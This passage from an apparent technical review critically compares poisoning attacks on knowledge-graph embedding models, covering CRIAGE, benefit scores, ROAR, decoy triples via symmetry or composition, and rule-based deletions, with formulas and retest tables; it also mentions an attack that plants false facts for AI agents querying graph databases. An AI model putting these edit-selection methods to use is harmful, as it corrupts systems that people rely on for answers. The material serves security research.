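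CRIAGE-FT may end up adding the rival triple (s, r, o₂) itself. The attack searches for a z′ that raises this triple's score, and a natural candidate is z(s, r), which the decoder would turn back into (s, r). Adding the rival triple does not help the attack if the evaluation also filters out added triples, but if the filter uses only the original graph, it is an easy way to make the target lose first place. The paper does not specify whether the attack excludes such triples.

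Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that the models for YAGO3-10 are more robust than those for WN18. The YAGO3-10 models did lose fewer points on the full test sets, but they had far fewer correct predictions to lose. DistMult lost about 27% of its correct first ranks to CRIAGE-Best on YAGO3-10 and 16% on WN18. On the uncertain triples, the YAGO3-10 models also lost more. The amount of poison differed too, since one addition per test triple comes to 3.5% of WN18's training data but only 0.5% of YAGO3-10's.

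CRIAGE-Add hurt ConvE less than it hurt DistMult in all four comparisons, but random additions hurt ConvE more. Pezeshkpour and colleagues take this to mean that ConvE is more robust to designed attacks. But the attack may be worse at finding good triples for ConvE, whose non-negative vectors make it hard to lower a score by adding facts. Ordinary decoding errors are probably not to blame, since ConvE's decoders were more accurate than DistMult's.

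### Decoded triples that break entity types

The paper lists some of the triples that CRIAGE-Add chose on YAGO3-10. Most of them are absurd.

| Model | Target triple | Added triple |
|---|---|---|
| DistMult | Quincy Promes, was born in, Amsterdam | Gmina Krzeszyce, has gender, Amsterdam |
| DistMult | Jalna District, is located in, India | United States, has won prize, India |
| DistMult | Princess Henriette, has child, Violante Bavaria | Al Jazira Club, plays for, Violante Bavaria |
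| ConvE | Brisbane Airport, is connected to, Boulia Airport | Victoria Wood, was born in, Boulia Airport |
| ConvE | Robert Louis, influences, David Leavitt | David Louhoungou, has gender, David Leavitt |

Pezeshkpour and colleagues observe that these additions are mostly aimed at changing the type of the target's object. A pair's vector z(s′, r′) has to point towards its correct objects, which for "has gender" are the entities for male and female. Adding (Gmina Krzeszyce, has gender, Amsterdam) therefore pulls Amsterdam's vector towards the genders and probably away from the region where cities lie. The influence formula favours implausible triples, which encourages such choices.

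The attack is therefore easy to detect in a graph that checks types. A rule that the object of "has gender" must be a gender would reject two of the five additions in the table, and a rule that only people play for teams would reject a third. The attacker could avoid this by considering only pairs and objects that satisfy the graph's rules, but there is no simple way to impose that condition on a decoder that returns one subject and one relation.

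CRIAGE can also help a defender. In another experiment, Pezeshkpour and colleagues added one random false triple next to each of 100 recorded facts and retrained DistMult. They then used CRIAGE to estimate how much each neighbouring triple supported the recorded fact, and picked the least supportive one as the false triple. This found 42% of the false triples, compared with about 20% for a random guess. When the false triple used the same relation as the fact, the figure rose to 55%. A triple that an attacker selects to lower a fact's score should be even easier to detect this way. However, the defender has to know which fact is under attack, and the experiment assumed that exactly one neighbour was false.

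### Finding the nearest real pair

Pezeshkpour and colleagues mention that, for DistMult, maximum inner-product search could also turn a vector into a pair, without the decoder. Given a query vector, this search finds the stored vector whose dot product with it is largest. They preferred the inverter network because they wanted one method for several models.

Such a search always returns a real pair, and it needs no optimised z′. The numerator of the influence formula contains zᵀH_o⁻¹z′, so the attacker can use −H_o⁻¹z as the query. In DistMult, z′ is the coordinate-wise product of e_s′ and e_r′, and for any query q

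q · z(s′, r′) = (q ⊙ e_r′) · e_s′

where ⊙ denotes the coordinate-wise product. The attacker can therefore search the entity vectors once for each relation, which means 37 searches for YAGO3-10.

Matching an optimised vector to its nearest pair leads to much the same place. The squared distance between −k·z and z′ is

k²‖z‖² + 2k(z · z′) + ‖z′‖²

The first term is the same for every pair, and for large k the second outweighs the third, so the nearest pair is the one whose dot product with z is most negative. Maximum inner-product search finds the same pair when H_o is the identity.

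The pair with the largest dot product is not always the best, because the search uses only part of the formula. In the running example, a pair with z′ = (−2, 2.5) has a dot product of 0.75 with the query (−1, −0.5), and one with z′ = (0, −1) has only 0.5. But the full formula predicts a fall of 0.08 for the first pair and 0.31 for the second, because the model already gives the first pair's triple a probability of 0.62 and its long vector makes the denominator large. The attacker can correct for this by computing the full formula for a few thousand pairs with large dot products.

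### Ranking plausible facts: ROAR

Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, also optimise vectors first, but then rank real facts by how well they fit those vectors. Their attack, ROAR, targets systems that answer multi-step questions, such as how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox and launches denial-of-service attacks. Such a system starts from the vectors of the entities in the question, applies a learned transformation for each relation, and returns the entity closest to the final vector.

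The attacker chooses a pattern, for example all questions about mitigating malware that targets BusyBox, and an answer that the system should give to them. The poisoning version of ROAR then works as follows:

1. The attacker trains a substitute system on a part of the graph, and does not need the victim's vectors or its exact architecture.
2. The attacker optimises the vectors of the entities named in the pattern and of their neighbours, while all other vectors stay fixed. The loss is the distance between the targeted questions and the desired answer, plus a weighted term that keeps other questions close to their correct answers.
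3. For each of these entities v, the attacker goes through the possible facts (v, r, v′) and keeps the plausible ones, in which r already links entities of the same two categories.
4. The attacker scores each remaining fact by how close v′ lies to the point that relation r predicts from the optimised vector of v, and adds the facts with the best fit to the graph.

Since the chosen facts only approximate the optimised vectors, the attacker may have to repeat the optimisation and the ranking.

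In the experiments, the substitute graph shared 50% or 70% of the victim's facts. Xi and colleagues measured the share of questions for which the attacker's chosen answer appeared among the top five. Poisoning raised this share from 10% to 86% for questions about medical treatments, from 5% to 55% for software vulnerabilities, and from 0% to 62% on a Freebase graph. The team also adapted two earlier poisoning attacks to the task, and these reached at most 36% on any graph. On other questions, MRR and the top-five share fell by at most 0.05.

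These results do not show whether ranking facts works better than an inverter network. Xi and colleagues attribute ROAR's advantage over the earlier attacks to its use of concrete questions in the optimisation, and they did not test a version with a decoder. ROAR also attacks different models from CRIAGE, so its percentages are not comparable with CRIAGE's results on DistMult and ConvE.

ROAR's measure of fit can score two facts equally even when one can pull an entity closer to the position the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker wants to move v from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and a relation predicts that linked entities have the same vector. Facts that link v to entities at (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) fit the wanted position equally well, but the first can pull v only halfway there, while the second can pull it the full distance. The benefit score of Zhang and colleagues would rank the second higher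 because it compares the fit at the new position with the fit at the old one.

ROAR optimises embeddings only to choose facts, and its experiments measure answers to multi-step questions. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes ROAR differently, as an attack on the embedding space that degrades link prediction. The attack in *Oracle Poisoning* does not need to optimise embeddings, because it targets AI agents that query a graph database directly. The attacker writes the false information that the agent is meant to find.

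### Is a decoder necessary?

Pezeshkpour and colleagues introduced the inverter network because they considered searching all possible additions, up to 4.5 million per target on YAGO3-10, intractable. But with the simplified influence formula, evaluating each candidate takes very little computation.

With 200-dimensional vectors, almost all the computation for each candidate is in the denominator's term z′ᵀH_o⁻¹z′, which takes about 200² = 40,000 multiplications. For 4.5 million candidates, that is roughly 2 × 10¹¹ multiplications per target. A graphics card that performs ten trillion operations per second would take about 0.04 seconds to do these and the accompanying additions. Attacking all 5,000 test triples would then take a little over three minutes, or about half an hour on a card running at a tenth of that speed.

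The attacker can avoid most of this work. The denominator is at least 1, so the predicted fall is at most (1 − φ) times the size of zᵀH_o⁻¹z′. For DistMult, computing this upper limit takes about 400 multiplications per candidate. The attacker computes it for every pair, sorts the pairs from highest to lowest, and evaluates the full formula in that order. The attacker can stop once the next pair's upper limit is below the best full value so far, because no remaining pair can do better. This finds the best real pair according to the formula, with no decoding error.

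ConvE needs more preparation because the attacker has to run its network on every pair to obtain z′. One pass is enough for all targets because z′ does not depend on the target. Storing the results for YAGO3-10 takes about 3.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

ROAR already enumerates a similar number of facts. The medical graph has about 85,000 entities and 52 relations, which gives 4.4 million possible facts for each optimised entity before the plausibility check. The benefit score of Zhang and colleagues takes only a few hundred multiplications per candidate for DistMult, so an attacker could also score all the additions instead of a small sample.

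A gradient search of a thousand steps would still take only about 40 million multiplications, thousands of times fewer than scoring every pair in full. This difference could matter on a far larger graph or for an attacker with many targets, although the decoder has to be trained first and its output layer also grows with the number of entities. On the benchmarks, the reduction in computation hardly seems worth the risk of decoding to a poor pair.

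Enumeration would make it possible to distinguish decoding errors from errors in the influence formula, such as its overestimates for long vectors, though it would not correct the formula. If the best real pair did much more damage than the decoded one, the problem would be in the inverter network, whereas if both did little damage, it would be in the formula. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the formula on small graphs and the decoder on real pairs, but did not compare the decoded triples with the best ones available.

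## How the two routes performed when retested

Zhang et al. and Pezeshkpour et al. each tested only their own attack, on different graphs and with different kinds of target. Bhardwaj et al. compared the two attacks under the same conditions in two papers, one on relation patterns and one on attribution. In both, the triples that CRIAGE's inverter network decoded did about as much damage as random additions. Additions with high benefit scores did slightly more damage than random ones in the relation-patterns paper and about the same in the attribution paper.

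In the attribution study, the attacker makes one edit per target, for up to 100 test triples that the victim model ranked first. The victim models are DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE and TransE, trained on WN18RR and FB15k-237. TransE ranked only 15 test triples first on WN18RR, so all of them were used as targets.

### Finding influential triples by similarity

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested their own attacks, in which the attacker looks for the influential triple, the recorded triple that most supports the target's prediction. In a deletion attack, the attacker then removes that triple.

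One way to find it is to compare feature vectors. A triple's feature vector lists the terms that the score function would otherwise add up. For DistMult it is

f(s, r, o) = e_s ⊙ e_r ⊙ e_o

which is (1, 0.5) for the target in the running example. ConvE's feature vector is z(s, r) ⊙ e_o, and TransE's is −(e_s + e_r − e_o). The attack picks the neighbouring triple whose feature vector is most similar to the target's. The measure of similarity is the dot product, the Euclidean distance or the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which ignores their lengths.

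The same three measures can compare gradients instead. The attacker computes the gradient of each triple's training loss with respect to all the model's parameters. Training on triples with similar gradients moves the vectors in similar directions, so deleting one triple should weaken the prediction of the other. The influence function also accounts for the curvature of the loss.

To create a triple to add, the attacker replaces one entity of the influential triple. If that triple is (s, r′, o′), the attacker replaces o′ with the entity whose vector is least similar to e_o′. For example, if Marie Curie's Polish citizenship supports the prediction that she was born in Warsaw, the attacker would add a triple that makes her a citizen of the entity whose vector is least similar to Poland's. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect the false triple to reduce the influence of the true one.

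DistMult's gradients show why this could work. Training on (s, r′, o′) pushes e_s along e_r′ ⊙ e_o′. If the replacement's vector is −e_o′, the false triple pushes e_s in the opposite direction. So if training on the true triple raises the target's score, training on the false one lowers it, and the false triple would also have a high benefit score. Real entities are rarely exact opposites, but the attacker has to compare only the 14,505 entities of FB15k-237 instead of its 3.4 million candidate additions.

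### Results for additions

The table shows the MRR on the targets, initially 1.00, after one addition per target. A "near" random addition contains one of the target's entities, while other random additions may lie anywhere in the graph. A dash means Bhardwaj and colleagues did not run CRIAGE on that model.

| Graph | Model | Random, near | Random, anywhere | Benefit score | CRIAGE | Feature cosine | Gradient cosine | Influence function |
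|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | – | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | error | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.81 | – | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 | – | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
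| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 | error | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | – | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

For DistMult on WN18RR, CRIAGE and the benefit score both lowered MRR to 0.98, compared with 0.99 for random additions. With 100 targets and two ranks for each, a difference of 0.01 means about four of the 200 ranks slipped from first to second. The best similarity methods lowered it to 0.89, a clear effect that still left most predictions intact.

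On FB15k-237, DistMult's MRR was 0.66 after CRIAGE, 0.64 after the benefit score, and 0.65 or 0.66 after random additions. No method lowered it below 0.61.

Random additions near the target did the most damage to TransE on WN18RR. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest this is because TransE's 15 targets mostly express hierarchies, such as one thing being part of another. In 13 of the 15 cases, the influential triple they found by feature cosine has the same relation as the target. Replacing one of its entities still leaves a triple that fits a hierarchy, so it may not hurt the prediction. With so few targets, one target dropping from first to second place on both sides lowers MRR by 0.03, so the differences between the better attacks mean little here.

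### Results for deletions

Deletions did much more damage on WN18RR. The table has the same format as the previous one, with a column for the dot product of feature vectors.

| Graph | Model | Random, near | Random, anywhere | Benefit score | CRIAGE | Feature dot product | Feature cosine | Gradient cosine | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
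| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.86 | – | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.71 | error | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.54 | – | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | – | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | error | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
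| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.62 | – | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

CRIAGE's deletions lowered DistMult's MRR on WN18RR to 0.73, compared with 0.87 for random deletions near the target. Deleting the triple with the most similar feature vector lowered it further, to 0.25, and took less than 0.1 seconds for all 100 targets, compared with 2.2 seconds for CRIAGE.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that deletion by benefit score works on TransE but not on multiplicative models. The benefit score did no better than random nearby deletions for DistMult and ComplEx on WN18RR, but it beat them in the other six combinations of model and dataset. For DistMult on FB15k-237, it did slightly more damage than the influence function.

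The influence function did no better than simple gradient similarity, although it took hundreds of times longer on WN18RR. This is surprising, because removing the Hessian on Nations cut the correlation with measured changes from 0.99 to 0.15. But the attack uses only the most influential triple, so errors further down the ranking don't matter. Damping may also have made the two methods more alike. Bhardwaj and colleagues added enough damping to make the Hessian positive definite, and a heavily damped Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

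### Reversed triples on WN18RR

WN18RR still contains symmetric relations, so for a target (s, r, o) the training graph often contains the reversed triple (o, r, s). The order of the factors does not matter in DistMult, so the reversed triple has the same feature vector as the target. Its cosine with the target is 1 and its distance is 0, so an attack using either measure will select it whenever the graph contains it. ComplEx behaves almost the same way if the relation's vector is close to real, which suits a symmetric relation.

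Much of the damage on WN18RR may come from deleting these triples. The rule-based model of Dettmers and colleagues, which detects only pairs of a triple and its reverse, had an MRR of 0.35 on WN18RR. DistMult ranked 38% of the test triples first, so the reversed triple could account for most of its targets. On FB15k-237, the rule-based model scored about 0.01, and the advantage of feature cosine over random nearby deletions was 0.10, compared with 0.62 on WN18RR. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a compatible explanation for the difference, based on the graphs' density. They say a prediction on FB15k-237 probably depends on a group of triples, so deleting one does less harm.

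The random deletions also fit this account. A WN18RR entity appears in about four training triples on average, so a target has around eight neighbours. If deleting one particular neighbour lowers MRR from 0.97 to 0.25 and deleting any other has no effect, random deletion would give an MRR of about 0.88, close to the measured 0.87.

Ranking triples by the dot product of their feature vectors with the target's can miss the reversed triple, because longer vectors tend to have larger dot products. In the running example, the reversed triple has features (1, 0.5) and a dot product of 1.25 with the target. A triple with features (3, −1) has a dot product of 2.5, although its cosine with the target is only 0.71.

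Deletion by benefit score has the same weakness. The gradient of the reversed triple with respect to e_s is (1, 0.5), the same as the target's, so with α = 0.5 its benefit score is 0.625. Another fact about s with the gradient (2, 1) scores 1.25 and would be deleted first. Comparing the gradients with respect to all the vectors ranks the reversed triple higher, because it shares all three vectors with the target. With gradients of the scores themselves, the dot product is 1.25 + 2 + 1.25 = 4.5 for the reversed triple. It is still 2.5 for the other fact if that fact shares only s with the target.

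CRIAGE also accounts for the movement of only one entity vector, so it underestimates the effect of an edit that moves all three of the target's vectors. The retraining test on Nations and Kinship could not reveal this problem because its candidates all shared the target's object, whereas the reversed triple has that entity as its subject.

### Where CRIAGE and the benefit score broke down

CRIAGE's formula assumes a binary cross-entropy loss, but the models in the attribution study used softmax cross-entropy. To check whether this put CRIAGE at a disadvantage, Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment on DistMult with binary cross-entropy. CRIAGE lowered MRR to 0.67 on WN18RR and 0.63 on FB15k-237, while feature cosine lowered it to 0.12 and 0.58. The loss therefore does not explain the gap for deletions. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not run this check for additions.

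On ConvE, CRIAGE stopped with an error because the Hessian was singular. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that different training settings might produce an invertible Hessian, but they know of no systematic way to find them. CRIAGE did run on ConvE in the relation-patterns paper, where the models were trained with binary cross-entropy and label smoothing, which replaces the labels 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values. Smoothing keeps the predicted probability p of a recorded fact from getting too close to 1, so the fact's weight p(1 − p) in H_o stays well above zero. This may have kept the Hessian invertible.

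Bhardwaj and colleagues used the released CRIAGE code and tested it only on DistMult and ConvE. They describe the method as limited to these two models, but the formula also covers ComplEx and has a variant for TransE. A deletion attack doesn't need an inverter network, because the attacker can evaluate the formula for every neighbouring triple. CRIAGE was not tested on ComplEx or TransE, so the missing results do not show that it fails on them.

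Additions by benefit score may have suffered as much from the preference for long vectors as from the random sampling of candidates.

### The relation-patterns paper

In their relation-patterns paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested both attacks on a much larger set of targets. They targeted every test triple that the clean model ranked in the top ten, which gave more than 1,000 targets per model on WN18RR and more than 3,000 on FB15k-237. The attacker adds one false triple for each of the target's two entities. For DistMult on WN18RR, this adds up to 2,630 false triples, or 3% of the training data, compared with 0.1% in the attribution study.

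The table shows the MRR on the targets. Random additions contain one of the target's entities.

| Graph | Model | No attack | Random | Benefit score | CRIAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 | – |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | – |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
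| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | – |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 | – |
| WN18 | DistMult | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| WN18 | ComplEx | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | – |
| WN18 | ConvE | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| WN18 | TransE | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.43 | – |

The benefit score beat random additions by up to 0.08 in eleven of the twelve rows and tied in the other. The comparison favored the benefit score, because Bhardwaj and colleagues ran it with two sample sizes and reported the more damaging result. But even the less damaging result beat random additions in six of the eight rows for WN18RR and FB15k-237. The attack seems to have a real but small effect, which 100 first-ranked targets may have been too few to reveal.

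CRIAGE was never more than 0.02 better than random, and for DistMult on WN18RR it was slightly worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues' own additions, which exploit patterns such as symmetry, lowered that model's MRR to 0.57, so false triples could still harm the models.

WN18 is the only graph on which both Pezeshkpour and colleagues and Bhardwaj and colleagues tested CRIAGE. In the original experiments, CRIAGE-Add clearly outperformed random additions on DistMult's full test set. The victim models differed a lot, however. The original DistMult ranked the correct entity first in 93% of cases across all test triples, while the later one did so in only 67% of cases, even though its targets were all triples it already ranked in the top ten. The later experiments also required CRIAGE to add triples around both entities instead of only the object.

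Other parts of the original studies remain untested. Neither paper by Bhardwaj and colleagues includes YAGO3-10, where CRIAGE did best, or lists separate results for CRIAGE-FT, the stronger variant. Zhang and colleagues included RESCAL and TransR among their victim models and allowed six or eight additions per target, so a failure with one addition does not show that eight would fail.

### Random edits and the choice of targets

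On FB15k-237, random additions and deletions anywhere in the graph each lowered the MRR on first-ranked targets by about a third for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, and by about a quarter for TransE. Random edits near the targets lowered it only slightly more.

The likely explanation is that the targets were bound to lose ground when the model was retrained. Suppose some triples each come first in 60% of training runs, depending on the random starting vectors. If researchers select the ones that come first in one run, only about 60% of them would be expected to come first in the next, even without an attack.

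The relation-patterns paper supports this explanation. Up to 6,684 random additions near the targets lowered DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237 only from 0.61 to 0.54, or 11%. In the attribution study, at most 100 random additions near the targets lowered MRR by 35%. The main difference is probably in the targets, because a triple ranked first can only fall after retraining, while one ranked eighth can also rise.

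The original studies show a similar pattern. Random deletions never lowered MRR by more than 0.03 for the targets that Zhang and colleagues drew at random. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues attacked YAGO3-10, random additions lowered DistMult's MRR from 0.458 to 0.442 for all test triples, and from 1.00 to 0.91 for the targets that DistMult ranked first by the narrowest margins.

On WN18RR, random edits anywhere in the graph left the MRR of first-ranked targets at 0.93 or higher, so retraining explains little of the damage there. Most of these targets may have ranked firmly first because the training data contained their reversed triples.

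The simplest control would be to retrain the model on the unaltered graph with new starting vectors, but neither paper by Bhardwaj and colleagues includes this in its result tables. The nearest substitute is random edits anywhere in the graph. If these show the effect of retraining alone, retraining accounts for 0.34 of the 0.39 that DistMult lost with the best additions on FB15k-237, and 0.32 of the 0.44 that it lost with the best deletions.

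The remaining 0.05 for additions is hard to distinguish from chance, because the two kinds of random edit differ by up to 0.04 on FB15k-237 and the tables include no measure of spread. The 0.12 for deletions is more convincing, particularly since feature cosine beat both kinds of random deletion for all four models.

### Deletions as explanations

Explaining a prediction and attacking it by deleting a triple both require finding the facts on which the prediction depends. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) treats the deletion attack of Zhang and colleagues as an explanation method and calls the triples with the highest benefit scores "necessary explanations".

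*eXpath* (2024) proposes another way to explain predictions and tests both attacks for the same purpose. Each method removes at most one fact for each of 100 predictions on which the model does well. The experiments cover ComplEx, ConvE and TransE on FB15k, FB15k-237, WN18 and WN18RR, and the results are averages over five runs. Deleting facts by benefit score lowered Hits@1 by 56% on average. CRIAGE, tested only on ComplEx and ConvE, lowered it by 16%, compared with 55% for the benefit score on those two models.

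This reverses the result for DistMult on WN18RR, where CRIAGE's deletions did more damage. *eXpath* restricts both attacks to facts about the target's subject, while the original CRIAGE considers only facts that share the target's object, so the restriction may have hurt CRIAGE. The *eXpath* results still show that CRIAGE can delete triples from the training data of ComplEx and ConvE.

*eXpath* and the attribution study also report conflicting results for the benefit score. The table shows the drop in Hits@1 after one deletion per target, as a percentage of its starting value.

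| Graph | Model | Random, near (attribution study) | Benefit score (attribution study) | Benefit score (eXpath) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 20 | 23 | 76 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 21 | 36 | 83 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 30 | 63 | 71 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 49 | 53 | 32 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 54 | 59 | 16 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 44 | 55 | 33 |

On WN18RR, the attack damaged ComplEx and ConvE much more in *eXpath*. The two implementations may rank candidates differently without the original code and weights. Restricting candidates to facts about the subject also leaves fewer long vectors to compete with the reversed triple.

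On FB15k-237, the deletions in *eXpath* did less damage than random deletions did in the attribution study. *eXpath* notes that TransE's ranks fluctuate without any attack but does not include random deletions in its comparison, so its results don't show how much of the 16% to 33% fall on this graph is due to the attack.

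## Attacks that choose triples without decoding

Much of the damage on WN18RR probably came from deleting reversed triples, which an attacker can find just by looking at the graph. Several attacks extend this idea by using regularities in the graph, such as symmetric relations or learned rules, to pick a complete triple, so they don't need to optimise a vector or decode it.

### Decoy triples and inference patterns

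In their relation-patterns paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues attack a target by promoting a false competitor, which they call a decoy triple. For the target (s, r, o), the decoy is (s, r, o′) on the object side and (s′, r, o) on the subject side. Since filtered ranking rules out adding the decoy itself, the attack adds other triples from which the model should infer it. It relies on one of three patterns:

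- **Symmetry:** (o′, r, s) implies (s, r, o′).
- **Inversion:** (o′, q, s) implies (s, r, o′) if q is the inverse of r, as "is owned by" is the inverse of "owns".
- **Composition:** (s, q₁, m) and (m, q₂, o′) together imply (s, r, o′). For example, someone born in a city that lies in Japan is probably Japanese.

The full attack has three steps. Composition needs all of them, inversion needs steps 1 and 2, and symmetry needs only step 2.

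1. The attacker chooses the relations to add. For multiplicative models, Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that a true fact has e_s ⊙ e_r ≈ e_o. An inverse relation q should then satisfy e_r ⊙ e_q ≈ 1 in every coordinate, and a composition should satisfy e_q₁ ⊙ e_q₂ ≈ e_r. For TransE, sums replace the products, and the sum for an inverse pair should be close to 0.
2. The attacker chooses the decoy entity o′. One method takes the entity that the model ranks just below o, another takes the entity whose vector has the largest cosine distance from e_o, and a third takes the entity for which the model most violates the pattern.
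3. For composition, the attacker chooses the middle entity m.

Step 2 measures the violation with a soft truth score. If the model assigns probability a to the added triple and b to the decoy, the statement that the first implies the second has a truth score of ab − a + 1. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the score is 0.19, a clear violation. But DistMult scores a triple and its reverse the same, so for symmetry a = b, and the truth score is lowest, at 0.75, when both are 0.5. So for DistMult, this method picks the decoy with the least certain prediction.

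Step 3 uses the same kind of score and keeps the m that gives the implication the highest truth score. If a is the combined probability of the two added triples and b is the decoy's probability, the score is 1 − a(1 − b). For a fixed b, this is highest when a is lowest, so the formula favours middle entities for which the model gives the added triples a low probability. Such triples may still change the vectors a lot, but they are unlikely to complete a pattern that the model has learned. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this step could be improved.

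### How well each pattern works

The table shows the MRR on the targets after the most damaging of the three ways to choose a decoy. Symmetry and inversion add one triple per decoy, and composition adds two.

| Graph | Model | No attack | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
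| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| WN18 | DistMult | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| WN18 | ComplEx | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| WN18 | ConvE | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
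| WN18 | TransE | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Symmetry did the most damage in eleven of the twelve rows. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their attacks beat the earlier ones in every case on WN18RR and FB15k-237. But in two of the eight cases, TransE on WN18RR and ComplEx on FB15k-237, adding triples by benefit score gave the same MRR as their attacks to two decimals.

Against DistMult, the symmetry attack comes close to adding the decoy (s, r, o′) itself, because training on (o′, r, s) raises the decoy's score by the same amount. But the filter does not remove the decoy from the comparison, because the graph contains only its reverse.

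The results fit this account. When the attacker chose decoys by cosine distance, DistMult's Hits@1 on WN18RR fell from 0.85 to 0.32. The MRR after the attack was 0.57, so 1/rank averaged about 0.37 when the target did not rank first. This corresponds to a rank between second and third, about where a target would fall if it lost to one decoy.

A decoy with a very different vector can also lower the target's own score. In the running example, if the decoy's vector is e_o′ = (−1, −0.8), training on (o′, r, s) pushes e_s along e_r ⊙ e_o′ = (−1, −0.4). The dot product of this direction with the target's gradient (1, 0.5) is −1.2, so the target's score falls. A close rival with the vector (1, 0.8) pushes e_s along (1, 0.4), which raises the target's score. The rival can still overtake the target, because its score starts only 0.1 lower and training also changes its own vector in a way that raises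 its score. Neither choice is consistently better. Cosine distance worked best for DistMult on WN18RR, and the rank-based choice did more damage to ComplEx.

Inversion had little effect on WN18RR and FB15k-237, probably because these graphs lack inverse relations. On WN18, which has them, it lowered ComplEx's MRR from 0.99 to 0.84, a larger drop than symmetry caused. It still had almost no effect on DistMult, possibly because of the rule in step 1. In DistMult, the inverse of a relation with the vector (1, 0.5) should also be near (1, 0.5), but the rule looks for (1, 2). The rule suits ComplEx better because the inverse of a relation there is its complex conjugate, and a number of length 1 multiplied by its conjugate is 1.

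The composition attack backfired on TransE, raising its MRR on WN18RR from 0.36 to at least 0.53 with all three kinds of decoy. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that WN18RR contains no composed relations and that adding the pattern helped TransE predict all triples, including the targets. The decoys' ranks also improved. However, the version of the symmetry attack that chose decoys by truth score also raised TransE's MRR, to 0.57, which their explanation does not cover.

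### Deleting the best explanation

The pattern attacks still use the model's learned vectors, but Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, describe an attack that needs only the training data and the target. They assume that a KGE model learns the same regularities as a program that learns explicit rules, so the fact behind the best rule should also influence the model's prediction.

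Their attack runs a rule learner called AnyBURL on the graph for 100 seconds. Each rule gets a confidence, which is the share of its predictions that are correct. The attacker then finds all the rules that predict the target from recorded facts and takes the one with the highest confidence. The facts that this rule used are the explanation. Betz and colleagues give three examples:

| Target | Explanation | Rule | Confidence |
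|---|---|---|---|
| Sawashiro has Japanese nationality | Sawashiro was born in Tokyo, and Tokyo is in Japan | People have the nationality of the country where they were born | 0.76 |
| Cheese contains carbohydrate | Milk contains carbohydrate | Cheese contains the nutrients that milk contains | 0.86 |
| "Breakable" is a related form of "break" | "Break" is a related form of "breakable" | The relation is symmetric | 0.92 |

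The attacker can delete the explaining fact, choosing one at random if there are two. Alternatively, the attacker can add a copy of that fact with one entity replaced by a random entity that has never appeared in that position with the relation. In the cheese example, this could add the claim that an actor contains carbohydrate. Selecting an edit takes about 0.05 seconds per target.

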